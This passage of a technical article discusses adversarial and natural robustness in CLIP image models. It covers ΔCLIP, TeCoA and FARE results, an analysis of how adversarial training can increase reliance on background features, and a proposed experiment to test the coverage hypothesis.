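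A weaker trade-off remains possible, because the paper does not compare ΔCLIP with a network trained the same way but without attacks. Such a network might score higher than ΔCLIP on renditions and ObjectNet. ΔCLIP is larger than the other two networks and trained on different pictures. Half its captions came from a captioning model, and it also had to learn to generate captions. ΔCLIP is well behind OpenAI's model on ImageNet-A, but so is the LAION model, which trained without attacks. The researchers note that OpenAI's private data seems to improve scores on that test.

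ΔCLIP's robust accuracy also differs sharply between subjects. Under attack, it keeps 96% of its accuracy on Stanford Cars, falling from 91.7% to 88.0%, but only 13% on the satellite pictures of EuroSAT, falling from 37.8% to 5.0%. The most likely reason is that the web has far more photographs of cars for sale than labelled satellite pictures. The number of classes cannot explain the difference, since EuroSAT has only ten, far fewer than Stanford Cars. FARE, which was fine-tuned on ImageNet, kept only a fifth of its accuracy on Stanford Cars. These results are good evidence for a moderate version of the coverage hypothesis: protection against attacks is strongest for subjects that appeared often in adversarial training, even if it also extends to some new styles.

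### Why resisting attacks can favour backgrounds

Spurious features may also explain the heavy losses of TeCoA and FARE on ObjectNet. These features, such as backgrounds, predict the label in training but have nothing to do with the object. Moayeri and colleagues prove that adversarial training can make a model rely on them more.

They analyse a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Let $\sigma_\theta^2$ be its ordinary mean squared error. When an attacker may change the features by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm, the expected worst-case squared error is

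$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80,\quad c_2=1-c_1^2 .$$

The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual of the attacker's norm and measures how far an attack can move the prediction. It is the length of the weight vector for an l2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights for an l-infinity attack. Adversarial training therefore makes this norm smaller, but somewhat increases the ordinary error.

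Suppose the animal and the background always agree in training and vary on the same scale. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the animal has an l2 norm of 1. A model that puts a weight of 0.5 on each makes the same predictions in training, but its l2 norm is 0.71. Training against l2 attacks therefore favours the second model, which uses the background. When the background contradicts the animal in a test, their contributions cancel and that model does no better than chance.

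Splitting the weight between the animal and the background doesn't help against l-infinity attacks, because 0.5 plus 0.5 is still 1. The result changes if the background varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone makes the same predictions, and the norm falls to 1/3. Training then favours the background over the animal. To tell tortoises from sea turtles, for example, a model could still use the colour of the water after a perturbation that hid a faint pattern on a shell.

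Tests on real networks support the theory for l2 attacks much more than for l-infinity attacks. Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a wrong class. Accuracy fell more than in ordinary networks for nine of ten networks trained against l2 attacks, but for only five of ten trained against l-infinity attacks. On Waterbirds, the counts were ten and six. Adversarial training of CLIP uses l-infinity attacks, where these results are split almost evenly.

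In another experiment, most CIFAR-10 training pictures had a faint red or green tint that matched their class. Networks trained on these pictures were more accurate under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. A misleading feature can thus raise measured adversarial robustness, contrary to the common view that such features cause adversarial weakness.

Perturbations can also weaken the reliance on backgrounds. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, work out when this happens for linear classifiers with one core and one spurious feature. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it to perturb every training example once, and fit a new classifier to the perturbed examples. They then test this second classifier on data where the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

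In a rough calculation, suppose the core feature points towards the right class by $\mu_1$ on average, and the spurious feature has size $\mu_2$ and agrees with the label in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. The spurious feature then points towards the right class by $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ on average. An l-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ lowers both averages by $\varepsilon$, so the feature with the smaller average loses a larger share of its usefulness. The table uses $\varepsilon=0.1$.

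| $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | $\zeta$ | Core feature loses | Spurious feature loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 10% | 4% |

Wang, Pan and Wang find that l-infinity perturbations can help in the first two rows, where the training data has moderate bias, or has strong bias but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. The perturbations do harm in the last row, where the bias is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate. Simulations agreed with the theory, including some that regenerated the perturbations at every step. All the data were artificial, and nobody knows how to measure the separability of features such as "background" in real photographs.

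These conditions might explain why adversarial training did so much more harm on ImageNet than on web pictures. If backgrounds predict the object less reliably on the web, perturbing web pictures should do less to strengthen a model's reliance on backgrounds. TeCoA and FARE, which fine-tuned on ImageNet, fell to around 40% on ObjectNet, while ΔCLIP, which trained on web pictures, scored 63.3%. The models differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would measure how much accuracy TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP each lose when an object appears against a misleading background.

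### How far coverage explains both

Most of the results broadly fit the coverage hypothesis. CLIP lost most of its accuracy on renditions when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed renditions from its training data, and it gains robust accuracy when its training includes attacks. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that large pretrained models can also lose their robustness when a shift becomes slightly stronger, and that further training on the shift improves their robustness. Adversarial perturbations could be just another condition that web pictures don't cover.

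Researchers can collect drawings once and use them to train any model, but whether a perturbation is adversarial depends on the weights of the network under attack. Images altered to fool a ResNet-152 lowered CLIP's accuracy only slightly, so a collection of them would include few that CLIP misclassifies because of the alteration.

Adversarial training has to keep generating new perturbations because the ones that fool the current network stop working as training changes its weights. It also cannot cover every perturbation within the budget, because even a single image has far too many.

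CLIP also responds differently to attacked pictures than to unfamiliar ones. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) estimated CLIP's uncertainty from its similarity scores. A well-calibrated model should be less certain about pictures unlike its training data, but CLIP was often more certain about attacked pictures than about clean ones. An attacker searches for inputs that match a wrong description well, so a gap in the training data is only part of the problem. The paper's remedy is another form of adversarial fine-tuning. Defences that work only at test time don't change the encoder, so we can't learn from them what training would have to change.

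Learning to handle perturbations also takes more of a network's capacity than learning to handle drawings. Mądry and colleagues found that some networks too small for adversarial training could end up giving every picture the same label, although ordinary training worked for them. The results for CLIP are consistent with this. At 4/255, FARE lowered ImageNet accuracy by 16 points for the small ViT-B/32 and by 4.5 points for the ViT-L/14, though different groups trained the two models and their settings may have differed. By contrast, adding renditions to CLIP's training pictures barely lowered its accuracy on photographs.

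Coverage therefore reasonably describes both kinds of robustness, but natural robustness needs more varied training images, while adversarial robustness needs training on perturbations found by searching for ones that fool the current network. The causes are separate in that practical sense. The results for GRACE and ΔCLIP suggest that any trade-off between the two kinds of robustness is modest when the training method and data are good.

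Four CLIP models could test this properly. Two would train only on photographs and two on a mixture of photographs and renditions, using the datasets that Mayilvahanan and colleagues have already sorted. In each pair, one model would train normally and the other adversarially. Under strict coverage, a model needs perturbed renditions in training to resist attacks on renditions, so the adversarially trained photograph model should keep a much smaller share of its rendition accuracy under attack than the adversarially trained mixture model. If the causes are separate, the two shares should be similar. If there is a trade-off, both adversarially trained models should have less effective robustness than their normally trained counterparts.
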